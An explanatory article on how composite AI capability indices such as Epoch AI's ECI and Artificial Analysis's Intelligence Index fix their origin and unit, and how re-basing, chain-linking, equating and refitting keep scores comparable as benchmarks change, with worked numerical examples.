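# Re-basing and anchoring capability scales: how composite AI indices are pinned to reference points and kept stable as benchmarks are added

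## What a composite index is and why its scale must be fixed

A composite AI index combines an AI model's scores on several benchmarks into a single number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Two current examples of composite indices are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, and the Intelligence Index, from Artificial Analysis, an organisation that runs its own set of tests on models. Researchers use such indices to follow progress over years and, in economics, to compare the prices of models that differ in quality.

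A composite index score has no natural zero or unit. The index's publisher must choose both, and must revisit the choice whenever the underlying benchmarks change.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

The simplest way to record progress would be to follow one benchmark for years, but benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models come to score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common saturation is among 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical error of that gap, then converted the result into an index from 0 to 1, where values near 1 mean that the top five models are indistinguishable. Twenty-nine benchmarks scored 0.7 or above, including 14 that scored 0.9 or above.

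The figure of 29 is less certain than it looks. When the researchers changed how strongly a test's size affects its error, only about a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed. Their index also rises when the top models all get similarly low scores, even though those models are far from finishing the test. Still, a large share of the benchmarks in use separate the leading models poorly.

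A very hard benchmark cannot rank weak models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT and GPT-2, OpenAI's language models from 2018 and 2019. Both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 is much better than GPT. Similarly, WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, cannot rank OpenAI's much later o1 and o3, because both would score nearly perfectly.

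No one runs every model on every benchmark. The data of Ho and colleagues cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contain only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, also notes that no benchmark covers all the models in its data, and that benchmarks saturate and drop out of use over time. An index that covers a long period therefore has to link old, easy benchmarks to new, hard ones.

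### Averages and latent scales

The obvious way to combine benchmark scores is to average them. The current version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 5.0.1, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category weighted 25%. Anyone who has the component scores can recompute the index by hand and see how much each test contributes.

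The level of a composite index depends on which tests it includes. Suppose two models score 90 and 80 on a test, and the publisher adds a harder one on which they score 20 and 5. Their averages fall to 55 and 42.5, though neither model has changed, and the gap between them grows from 10 points to 12.5. If the second model had scored 45 on the new test, it would have overtaken the first.

A latent-scale model goes about it differently. It comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that educational testers developed to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each AI model has a capability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and one logistic formula connects them:

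expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Fitting the model means finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes whose expected scores are closest to the observed scores. When an AI model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how fast the expected score moves away from 50% as capability rises or falls. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

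| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

(The slopes are rounded, so a reader who recomputes the table may be a percentage point out.)

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 much better than WeirdML does, but it reaches saturation, the flat upper end of its curve, at a lower capability level. By the formula, a model at 165 would score about 98% on ARC-AGI and a model at 170 about 99%. That five-point increase in capability raises the score by one percentage point, while an increase from 145 to 150 raises it by 24. On WeirdML, the models at 165 and 170 would score about 83% and 88%, which is still a usable difference.

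Now take the two models from the averaging example again. Give the first test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Scores of 90% and 80% then correspond to capabilities of 2.20 and 1.39. When the harder test arrives, a difficulty of 2.92 and a slope of 1.92 reproduce the scores of 20% and 5% exactly, and the two capabilities stay where they were. The low scores show up as a property of the test. (With only two models such an exact fit is always available. A third model can upset it.)

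### Two free choices

The first step of that calculation, putting the first test at 0 and 1, was arbitrary. The data could not have settled it, because the formula gives the same expected scores when the scale is shifted or stretched. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged. Multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by some number k and dividing all slopes by k leaves the product of slope and difference unchanged. In the ARC-AGI column, for example, a model at 150 has a product of 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966. If the scale is multiplied by ten, the product becomes 0.021 × 46, which is also 0.966, so the expected score stays at 72%. Ho and colleagues call the two operations an additive shift and a multiplicative rescale.

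So infinitely many sets of numbers fit the scores equally well, and someone has to choose two of the numbers, one to set the origin and one to set the unit. Two are enough only if shared models connect all the benchmarks. If one group of models had been tested only on the old benchmarks and another only on the new ones, each half of the scale could shift independently.

There are several ways to make the decision:

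- Fix one benchmark's difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues put WinoGrande at difficulty 0 and slope 1.
- Fix two models. The published ECI scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.
- Fix the mean and the spread of a population. The SAT, the American college admission test, long had a scale on which a chosen group of candidates averaged 500 with a standard deviation of 100, as Dorans (2002) recounts in *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions*.
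- Fix a sum over benchmarks. Before it converts its results to the published scale, Epoch AI requires all difficulties to add up to zero and all slopes to multiply to one.

A scale can also combine different kinds of reference point. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) sets zero at the capability of one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and uses as its unit one standard deviation of capability across all the models with a price.

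An anchor is a model or benchmark whose position is fixed in this way, and every other position on the scale is relative to it. For a single set of scores, the publisher's choice of method doesn't affect the predictions, since a simple formula converts one scale into another. The choice matters once the data change. Suppose the publisher requires the benchmark difficulties to sum to zero, and three benchmarks have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. If a new benchmark has a difficulty of 4 on that scale, the publisher must subtract 1 from every difficulty to bring the sum back to zero, and therefore 1 from every capability as well. Every model loses a point because a hard benchmark was added, much as happened with the average.

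A reference population can drift in the same way. According to Dorans, from 1926 the SAT's administrators reset the mean to 500 for each year's candidates, so nobody could compare scores across years. From 1938 they held the test twice a year and set the mean to 500 for each sitting, so a candidate who sat with the abler group got a lower score for the same performance. Anchoring the scale to a fixed model or benchmark avoids this, but because the anchor cannot move, any error in its own scores appears as a change in all the others.

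### Re-basing, chain-linking, equating and refitting

Price statisticians and school examiners met these problems long before anyone ranked AI models, and the vocabulary comes from them.

Re-basing means changing the origin, unit or benchmark set of an index, which gives the same model a different number. In February 2026 the EU's statistical office moved the euro area's consumer price index from a base of 2015 = 100 to 2025 = 100. On the old base, Eurostat's *Harmonized Index of Consumer Prices* stood at 129.25 in November 2025 and 129.49 in December, a rise of 0.19%. The rise is still 0.19% after both figures are divided by the same constant. France sells bonds whose payments follow the ratio of two values of a version of the index that excludes tobacco. Agence France Trésor's *New reference year for the Harmonised Index of Consumer Prices* (2026) explains how the December 2025 figure is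 used to convert between bases without changing those payments.

Chain-linking joins successive versions of an index by comparing the items that appear in both. Eurostat's *Glossary:Chain index* (2021) defines the simplest form, in which statisticians compare each period only with the one before and multiply the comparisons together. In an example from the European Commission, two components with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 go from 160 and 120 to 180 and 100, so their weighted sum rises from 152 to 164, or by about 8%. Multiplying the previous year's index of 148.0 by the ratio of these sums gives 159.7.

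Models scored under both the old and new versions of an AI index link the two versions. The scale of the Artificial Analysis index changes whenever its benchmarks do. Zhang and colleagues use a chain-linked form of this index because it covers every model version in their data, while their own latent scale covers 88%. The method's weakness is that the links are multiplied together, so an error in one passes into every later value.

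Equating uses shared test-takers or shared questions to put scores from different tests on one scale. Examiners adjust scores for each test's difficulty so that nobody gains from having taken an easier one (Kolen, 1988). For instance, the SAT's verbal test of June 1940 included questions from the April test, which linked their scores.

England's tests for pupils at the end of primary school use trial data for the same purpose. The questions are new each year, and *Understanding scaled scores at key stage 2* explains that officials convert raw marks into a scaled score on which 100 always stands for the expected standard. Reaching 100 in mathematics took 58 marks out of 110 in 2025 and 56 in 2026 (Schools Week, *Scaled scores for 2026 key stage 2 SATs announced*, 2026). The conversion is nonlinear. In the *2026 key stage 2 scaled score conversion tables* (2026), 56 to 59 marks all give a scaled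 score of 100, while near the top of the range one extra mark adds a full point.

A refit estimates all capabilities and difficulties again after data is added or changed. The international school study TIMSS did this in 2023. Statisticians at the TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center (2024) estimated the properties of the test questions from the 2019 and 2023 answers together, which gave them a second set of results for the 2019 pupils in addition to the published one. They then put the new results on the old scale with a linear transformation that aligned the two 2019 distributions. Latent-scale indices of AI need the same treatment because every refit can move old values. Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly even for models whose own data has not changed.

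### Changes that keep the gaps and changes that do not

The word "re-basing" covers two operations with very different consequences. One is a linear change of scale, which multiplies every score by a positive constant and adds another constant. This preserves the order of the models and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. If one gap was twice as large as another, it still is, and a doubling in the pace of progress is still a doubling. A statement such as "ten points a year" no longer holds, because the size of a point has changed. It follows, as Epoch AI advises its readers, that absolute values and absolute rates on the ECI mean nothing by themselves, but comparisons between models and relative changes in the rate are meaningful.

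Percentage differences between scores on a capability scale are meaningless because the scale's zero point, like its unit, can be chosen freely. A model at 150 looks 15% better than a model at 130, but subtracting 100 from every score puts them at 50 and 30, a difference of 67%. Percentage changes in a price index are more reliable because rescaling it, as defined by UNECE (1999), the United Nations' economic commission for Europe, means multiplying or dividing the whole series by a constant, which leaves zero in place.

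The other operation, changing the benchmarks, can alter the relative sizes of the gaps between models. Suppose a third model in the earlier example scores 70 on the first test and 10 on the new one. The three models were evenly spaced on the first test, at 90, 80 and 70. Their new averages are 55, 42.5 and 40, and no choice of origin and unit will make those evenly spaced.

The latent-scale model also fits the new test poorly. The parameters that matched the first two models' scores predict about 2% for the third model on this test, but it scored 10%. Refitting has to trade off errors across the scores by adjusting capabilities, difficulties or slopes, which changes the spacing between the models. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single capability does not explain every score. If it did, new benchmarks would only make the estimates more precise. In their data, Claude models do better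 than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several do worse on GeoBench, which tests the use of images, while Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Adding more coding benchmarks to an index would presumably raise Claude models relative to Gemini models.

Publishers often carry out both operations on the same day. Eurostat's *Glossary:Base year* (2024) notes that rates of change should ideally be the same before and after a re-basing, but that statistical offices often use the occasion to introduce new methods, which alter those rates. The SAT's 1995 re-basing also combined the two. By 1990 the average verbal score had fallen to about 425 on a scale built around 500, and the mathematics average was near 475. On some editions a perfect verbal paper converted to only 760 or 770 before the examiners raised it to 800. The College Board replaced its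 1941 reference group with one from 1990. According to Dorans, it first reshaped the distribution of scores into a normal curve and then applied a linear transformation. This changed the relative gaps between candidates' scores even though their answers were the same.

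## How Artificial Analysis re-bases an average of benchmarks

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average, and nothing in that calculation keeps the scale in place when the tests change, which they do often. The current version, 5.0.1, came out in November 2026, only weeks after version 5.0. Artificial Analysis weights its nine evaluations like this:

| Category | Evaluation | What the model does | Weight |
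|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Works on multi-week business projects and hands in files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Automates workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Carries out tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% |
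| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out research tasks in a terminal | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions, with credit for not inventing answers | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers 1,000 difficult exam questions | 10% |

Eight of these produce percentages, which go straight into the average, but AA-Briefcase's result has to be converted first. Part of it comes from judges who compare two models' work on the same task. A statistical model turns the wins and losses into Elo ratings, like those used in chess. Elo ratings have no natural origin either, so Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5, at medium reasoning effort, to 1,000. It then subtracts 500 from each rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. GPT-5.5 gets 0.25, and because AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%, this adds 3.75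 points to the model's index score. Another 100 Elo points would add 0.75 index points.

The average therefore contains a small anchored scale. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's rating when the model joins the index, so models added later don't move it. Ratings can still change when the fitting method does. In autumn 2026, the company kept GPT-5.5 at 1,000 but switched to a method that accounts for how reliable each judge is. The other ratings shifted, although the company says the order of the models mostly stayed the same.

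### Fourteen entries in the version history

The company's version history has 14 entries since January 2024, nine of them from 2026. The first entry covers versions 1.0 to 1.3, and version 2.1 lasted one day.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes version 3.0 of the index, from September 2025, as an equally weighted average and names ten evaluations in it, so each counts for a tenth. None of the ten remains in its original form in version 5.0.1. Version 4.0, which introduced category weights in January 2026, dropped three of them, and the other seven were gone by October. Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench have successors in the current index, but with different questions or tasks. Version 3.0 can therefore be linked to version 5.0 only through models scored on both.

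Artificial Analysis also changed the category weights. Version 4.0 gave each of its four categories 25%. Version 4.1 raised the category for agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) to 34% and cut general knowledge to 18%. Version 5.0 returned to equal weights, with some new category names. A model good at agentic work but poor at recall would have gained from the June change to version 4.1 even if the tests had stayed the same.

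The company has openly acknowledged the conflict between keeping its index stable and keeping it relevant. When it released version 4.2 in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through a run of major model launches, but then brought some of them forward because progress was so fast. When the company comments on how an update affects comparison with earlier scores, it tends to discuss how models rank. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote that rankings remained largely consistent after the August patch, version 4.1.1, and that scores rose slightly because of better grading.

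### The same history in archived pages

Zhang, Zhang and Xu needed a stable scale for their study of how quickly AI models lose their share of revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models. The study requires comparing each model's capability with that of every other model on sale in the same week. They rebuilt the history of the Artificial Analysis index from monthly Internet Archive copies of the company's leaderboard, starting in April 2024, and took the latest figures from the company's data service. The result covers 785 model versions.

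A released model's weights don't change, so if all the models that appear in two successive copies of the index jump in score, the scale must have moved. Zhang and colleagues looked for sudden shifts in the median ratio of new to old scores. They count three named versions of the index since 2024 and at least five more re-basings under an unchanged name. The median ratios across re-basings ranged from 0.56 to 0.88. At 0.56, a typical model with a score of 50 would have dropped to 28 with no change in its capabilities.

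The company's version history suggests that it disclosed the changes to the scale for most of the five dates, although the name stayed the same.

| Shift in the archived scores | Nearest change in the company's history |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Version 3.0, 2 September 2025 |
| October 2025 | None: version 3.0 ran until December |
| February 2026 | Version 4.0, January 2026 |
| July 2026 | Version 4.1, June 2026 |
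| October 2026 | Versions 4.2 to 4.3.2, from September, or version 5.0, 27 October |

Monthly copies can show a change some weeks late, which probably explains February and July. They also merge changes that come close together, such as the four versions that appeared between early September and October 2026. Only the shift of October 2025 has no counterpart. The name "Intelligence Index" stayed the same throughout, so someone who downloads a column of scores under that name cannot tell from the column alone that the scale moved.

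The size of the shifts fits what was reported at the time. According to VentureBeat, the top models scored 50 or below on version 4.0, compared with 73 on the previous version, a ratio of about 0.68.

### Chain-linking by regression

Zhang and colleagues repaired the series in two ways. The first keeps the company's composite and removes the jumps with a regression:

log(score of model i in copy t) = quality of model i + shift of copy t + error

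The regression assigns each model a single quality across all copies and each copy a single shift across all models. The shifts account for the re-basings, and the qualities are the repaired scores. The regression uses all the copies at once, unlike the simplest form of chain-linking, which multiplies together comparisons between neighbouring copies.

Suppose two models score 60 and 50, and after a re-basing they score 42 and 35. Each new score is 0.7 times the old one, a fall of 0.357 in logarithms, so the regression sets the shift of the new copy at −0.357 and fits all four scores exactly. Now suppose a third model scores 49 on the new scale and has no old score. Removing the shift means dividing by 0.7, which gives the new model 70 on the old scale. This is sensible because the new model scores a sixth higher than the best old model both before and after the conversion.

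If the second model falls to 30 instead of 35, the ratios are 0.7 and 0.6, and no single shift can match both. The regression uses their geometric mean, 0.648, which puts the new model at 75.6. Linking through only the first old model would put it at 70, and through only the second, at 81.7. The old models' scores also change, to 62.4 and 48.1. The first model led the second by 20% on the old tests and by 40% on the new ones, and it leads by 30% on the repaired scale.

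The uneven case is the realistic one. The index went from version 4.1 to version 4.3 between June and September 2026, and the company's announcements include four models scored on both versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave MiMo-V2.5-Pro a 42 on version 4.1 in June, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the other three models' scores on that version in July. Artificial Analysis's launch post for version 4.3 gives the new version's scores for all four.

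| Model | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 | Ratio | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | 0.83 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | 0.80 | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 44 | 0.77 | 13 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | 0.62 | 16 |

The four models rank in the same order on both versions, but the lower a model's old score, the larger the share of it the model lost. Claude Fable 5 kept 0.83 of its old score and MiMo-V2.5-Pro kept 0.62, a difference much too large to come from rounding the published scores to whole points. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 on version 4.3. On the old scale, that would be about 64 if linked through Claude Fable 5 alone, about 86 if linked through MiMo-V2.5-Pro alone, and 71 if estimated by a regression on all four models.

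(Subtracting a constant would have worked better here. Losses of 10 to 16 points put the new model somewhere between 63 and 69. But a regression on the logarithm of the score can only look for a constant ratio.)

Switching to harder tests can lower a weaker model's score by a larger proportion than a stronger model's. Suppose the publisher moves 20% of the weight from a saturated test, on which two models both score 90, to a new test on which the stronger model scores 40 and the weaker scores zero. Both lose the 18 points they earned from the old test, but the stronger model gains 8 from the new one. If they started at 60 and 42, they end at 50 and 24, so the ratios of new score to old are 0.83 and 0.57.

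If weaker models generally lose proportionally more, newly released leading models would come out too high. The regression estimates each shift from all the models that span it, and most of those are far below the frontier. In the marketplace data of Zhang and colleagues, the 90th percentile of the chained index is about 2.8 times the median. The estimated shift would therefore fit the typical model but overstate how far the scale moved at the top. Four models, three of them near the top, are weak evidence for a general pattern, but they show that the assumption of one ratio for all models can fail by a wide margin.

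### A scale with GPT-4o at zero

The second repair is to drop the company's composite and fit a latent-scale model to the separate benchmark results. The model is a slightly different form of the one already described, and Zhang and colleagues use it as their main measure of capability.

Zhang and colleagues first decide what counts as one test. A benchmark can change while keeping its name, for instance when Artificial Analysis corrects the answer key. They treat a benchmark as a new test if more than half of the models scored in two successive copies have a new score and the median change is at least one percentage point. They drop tests with fewer than 15 scored models. This leaves 40 tests from 33 columns of results, from the knowledge test MMLU and ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers, to the agentic tests of 2026.

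Next they convert each percentage p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), after moving scores below 0.5% or above 99.5% to those limits. Ratings stay as they are, and each item is put on a standard scale. The model is then a straight line for each item:

converted score = intercept + loading × capability + noise

The intercept corresponds to difficulty (an easy test has a high intercept), and the loading corresponds to the slope. Each test also has its own noise level, so an erratic test has less influence on the estimates.

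Models tested on benchmarks from different periods connect those periods. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, has results on 17 items that run from 2024 to 2026. Suppose, leaving noise and standardisation aside, that it scores 70% on an old test and 10% on a new one, and that a better model, one unit above it, scores 88% and 25%. These scores determine a line for each test that relates the log-odds of a score to capability. A third model, tested only on the new test, scores 50%, which has log-odds of zero. The line for the new test reaches zero two units above GPT-4o, so the third model is placed there. The line for the old test implies that the third model would have scored about 96% on that test.

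The two shared models' scores fell to 0.14 and 0.28 of their old values, so chain-linking by ratio would put the third model at about 250% on the old test. The latent scale gives each test its own line, so the shared models' scores don't need to fall in proportion.

The link depends on the assumption that a model's capability stays the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues therefore identify models by Artificial Analysis's permanent identifiers, and they count a separate version when a developer updates the weights behind an existing name. They also need enough overlap. Half of the versions have results on 17 or more items, and the median uncertainty in a version's capability is 0.12 units (one standard deviation).

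### A unit made from a population's spread

The scale puts GPT-4o at zero, and one unit is one standard deviation across all the models with a price. A model with a value of 1.5 is one and a half standard deviations above GPT-4o.

A unit like this is easy to interpret and doesn't depend on the scores of one or two particular models, but it changes with the population of models included. If developers release many small, cheap models, the spread grows and the unit grows with it, so the gap between any two given models becomes a smaller number. Setting the origin at GPT-4o doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only the zero.

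The marketplace data show how large the effect can be. The spread of capability among the versions customers were buying was 0.54 units before May 2025 and 0.77 afterwards. If the researchers had used each period's spread as its unit, a gap that counted as 1.0 in the first period would have counted as 0.70 in the second. They avoid this by computing the unit once, across both periods. A later edition of the study with another year of models would still have a different unit, so its figures would need to be converted before being compared with the present ones.

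Some results don't depend on the unit. The best capability on sale rose by 1.03 units a year, and Zhang and colleagues also estimate that demand responds to capability with a coefficient of 2.74 per unit. The product of these two numbers, about 2.8, is the yearly rate, in logarithms, at which a model with a very small market share loses share when its rivals keep pace with the frontier. If the population's spread were 25% larger, yearly growth would be 0.82 units and the coefficient would be 3.43, but their product would still be about 2.8.

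### A rank correlation of 0.99

Zhang and colleagues find a rank correlation of 0.99 between their two repairs across the versions in their data, so either repair gives nearly the same list of models in the top tenth for a given month. They use the chained index to identify those models.

A rank correlation doesn't measure spacing, because it replaces each value with its position in the order. Suppose the chained index gives three models 70, 60 and 50, and the latent scale gives them 1.0, 0.9 and 0.0. The rank correlation is 1, even though the models are evenly spaced on the first scale, while on the second the top two are almost level and the third is far behind. The four models in the table above would also have a rank correlation of 1 between versions 4.1 and 4.3. The problem of a stable ranking hiding changes in spacing comes up again with the price index in *The Price of Intelligence*.

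A coefficient of 0.99 is also weaker evidence of agreement between the two scales than it sounds. The models range from small ones given away free to the best on the market, so almost any sensible measure would put most pairs in the same order. Both scales also start from the same company's tests. The coefficient could be this high even if the scales ordered the five best models differently, and those models are of most interest.

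The spacing is likely to differ because converting scores to log-odds stretches differences near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% is a step of 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% is a step of only 0.04. Both gains count the same in the company's average, and taking the logarithm of that average does not distinguish a test near its ceiling from any other.

The demand estimates come closer to testing whether the two scales space models similarly, because a regression slope depends on how far apart the models are. With the chained index over the same weeks, the capability coefficient is 3.00 per logarithmic unit. Zhang and colleagues equate 0.25 of those units with about 0.28 standard deviations on the latent scale, so the coefficient converts to roughly 2.7 per standard deviation. The latent scale itself gives 2.74. The standard errors are around 0.4, so the two estimates agree closely. This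 supports using either scale in this demand model, but the coefficient is an average over hundreds of models, so the scales could still disagree on how far the frontier moved in a particular quarter, for example.

### What a plain average is good for

Despite the trouble over repairs, Artificial Analysis's average has advantages over a latent scale, and the first is that people can check it. Kim and colleagues wanted scores for several models that the company hadn't listed, so they ran what they could of the version 3.0 tests themselves, following the published methods, and took the mean. For GPT-5 they list eight results (76, 27, 87, 85, 94, 85, 43 and 73), which average 71.25, and the index value in their table is 71. A reader can redo this in a minute, whereas checking one value on the latent scale of Zhang and colleagues would take the results of all 733 versions on it and a simulation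 with thousands of steps.

Averaging also makes a model's score depend only on its own answers. The exception is the Elo component, which compares models with one another, so the company freezes it. On a latent scale, by contrast, every refit can change existing scores.

There are also practical reasons to replace tests. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June because it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough, and dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, in September for the same reason. A test that all the candidates pass doesn't help someone choose between them. Old tests can also measure the wrong thing. Kim and colleagues compared their reconstructed index with the average success of the same models, working alone, on six agentic benchmarks, and found a correlation of only 0.45. Three models with an index value of 75 succeeded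 on 45%, 36% and 34% of the tasks in BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark. The reconstruction left out version 3.0's two agentic tests, so the official index might have correlated somewhat better, but the result supports the company's move towards agentic tests.

An update can be useful to someone choosing a model because it changes the gaps between scores. With version 5.0 of its index, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weights model (one whose parameters anyone can download) widened from 3 points to 12. Someone tracking the gap over time would have to exclude that jump because the set of tests also changed, but the 12-point gap is still relevant to deciding whether an open model is good enough for research and coding tasks like the new ones.

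The first advantage is shrinking, however. The company has moved weight to evaluations with private tasks or answers to make it harder for developers to train for the tests. Their share of the index rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in version 4.2 and 45% in version 4.3, and it is now 60%. Outsiders can still average the company's published results, but they can no longer run most of the index on a model of their own, as Kim and colleagues did.

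Raschka (2026), who maintains an online gallery of model architectures, notes that Artificial Analysis's pages may show a newer AA-Briefcase rating than the frozen one used in the index. An average of the displayed results can therefore differ from the published index, so he copies the published figure rather than recalculating it. He keeps scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 in separate fields, with the date of each snapshot, and warns that a difference between versions may come from changes in the tests. In early November 2026, 15 of the 87 models in his gallery with a page at Artificial Analysis had a version 5.0 score. For the rest, he leaves that field empty rather than converting the old score.

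Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index. The Progress Index is intended to track capability over time on one continuous scale, while the Intelligence Index still changes as its tests change.

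## How the Rosetta Stone study pins a scale to one benchmark

Epoch AI also set out to track capability on one continuous scale, the ECI. Its method comes from the Rosetta Stone paper, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind published in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *Overview* of the ECI still refers readers to that paper for technical details. The paper anchors its own scale to one benchmark, WinoGrande, while the ECI is anchored to two models. GPT-5's capability is therefore 2.65 on the paper's scale and 150 on the ECI.

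### Which scores go in

Before fitting anything, Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three scores or fewer, leaving 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI had run five of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, including FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. The other results came from outside sources, which often test different models in different ways. If a model had several results on one benchmark, they kept the highest. They left out systems built for a single benchmark, such as the many agents for SWE-bench Verified, because these rarely have scores elsewhere and their estimated capabilities could have been unrepresentative. The main analysis starts in 2023 and, according to Epoch AI's summary of the study, includes models up to 17 November 2025.

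Every benchmark score has the same weight. MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, contributes one number per model, and so does a test with a hundred. If someone split MMLU into two halves of similar difficulty, it would count double, although the questions and answers would be the same. Ho and colleagues point out this flaw, which they accepted because results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks.

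### The fit, step by step

The study fits the logistic formula given earlier in these steps:

1. Every capability and difficulty starts at 0 and every slope at 1, so every expected score starts at 50%.
2. A standard least-squares routine adjusts these numbers to make the squared differences between expected and observed scores as small as possible.
3. A penalty of strength 0.1 on the squares of the parameters discourages large values.
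4. WinoGrande's slope stays at 1, which sets the unit.
5. The researchers then shift all capabilities and difficulties by the same amount, so that WinoGrande's difficulty is 0.

The fit takes a computer a few seconds. It estimates 253 free parameters (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus the two that the anchor fixes), with about five scores for each.

Zero on this scale is the capability at which a model would score 50% on WinoGrande. One unit is the improvement that would take a model from 50% to 73% on that test, or from 73% to 88%. The notable models the study lists range from Claude 2 at 1.40 to GPT-5 at 2.65, which correspond under the formula to WinoGrande scores of 80% and 93%.

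Few people have an intuition for WinoGrande scores, so Ho and colleagues suggest comparing gaps between models with the gap between GPT-4, at 1.60, and GPT-5, at 2.65. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4.

### Why the link depends on overlap

As on the latent scale of Zhang and colleagues, models tested on more than one benchmark connect the benchmarks, so a model can have a position relative to WinoGrande without a WinoGrande score. Older models can link WinoGrande to MMLU, and later ones can link MMLU to GPQA Diamond.

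Attaching a benchmark takes at least two shared models with different capabilities, because one isn't enough to determine the benchmark's slope. Suppose the only shared model has a capability of 1.5 and scores 50% on the new test. The test's difficulty is then 1.5, but its slope is unknown. A newer model that scores 73% would be at 2.5 if the slope is 1, and at 2.0 if the slope is 2.

This is why Ho and colleagues require at least four scores per model. When they varied the requirement, the capabilities stayed similar, but with a weaker requirement, more models came out much higher or lower than expected.

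Errors also pass along the chain. If developers had trained the shared models on material resembling the newer test, those models would score higher on it than their general capability warrants. The fit would then underestimate the test's difficulty, and therefore also the capability of later models whose position depends on that test.

### What the penalty does to the origin

Without a penalty, the choice of anchor could only shift and stretch the scale. But the penalty depends on how far each number is from an arbitrary zero, so the choice of anchor can also change the relative spacing of the numbers. Ho and colleagues do not discuss this side effect, but it follows from the arithmetic.

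A simplified case shows how it works. Hold the benchmarks fixed, and suppose a model's scores alone would put it at position x. Let w stand for the strength of that evidence, which grows with the number of informative scores. Minimising w × (C − x)² + 0.1 × C² gives a capability of

C = x × w / (w + 0.1)

Suppose two models would both be placed at 2.0 by their scores alone, but one has w = 10 and the other has w = 1. The well-tested model ends up at 1.98 and the thinly tested one at 1.82, so the second looks weaker only because it has fewer scores. If the zero is set where the two models are, both have x = 0 and neither moves, so there is no gap between them.

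The penalty pulls estimates towards whichever point is zero during the fit. Ho and colleagues shift WinoGrande to 0 only afterwards, and the scores don't determine the origin during the fit. If the penalty covers both capabilities and difficulties, the routine will settle where the sum of their squares is smallest, which puts their overall average at zero. Most of these values belong to models, so thinly tested models drift towards the middle of the field. If the researchers had fixed WinoGrande at 0 from the start, the pull would have been towards WinoGrande, which is downwards for every model on their list. The choice of zero makes little difference for a model with many informative scores.

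The unit matters for the same reason. On the published ECI scale, ARC-AGI's slope is about 2.6 times WeirdML's, so setting ARC-AGI's slope to 1 would make every gap about 2.6 times as large as setting WeirdML's to 1 would. The squared gaps would be nearly seven times as large, so a penalty of the same strength would compress the scale more.

Later work at Epoch AI reduced or removed the pull on positions toward zero. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) anchors a mathematics index to a single question of median difficulty, again with slope 1 and difficulty 0, and sets the penalty on difficulties at only 0.0001, against 0.378 on slopes. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current ECI fit treats all capabilities and difficulties between −50 and 50 on its raw scale as equally likely in advance, so it doesn't favour values near zero.

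### Other anchors and other benchmarks

The study's main finding about progress is that the frontier, meaning the best models at the time of their release, rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.67). A gap of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues varied several of their choices to see how much the estimates depend on them.

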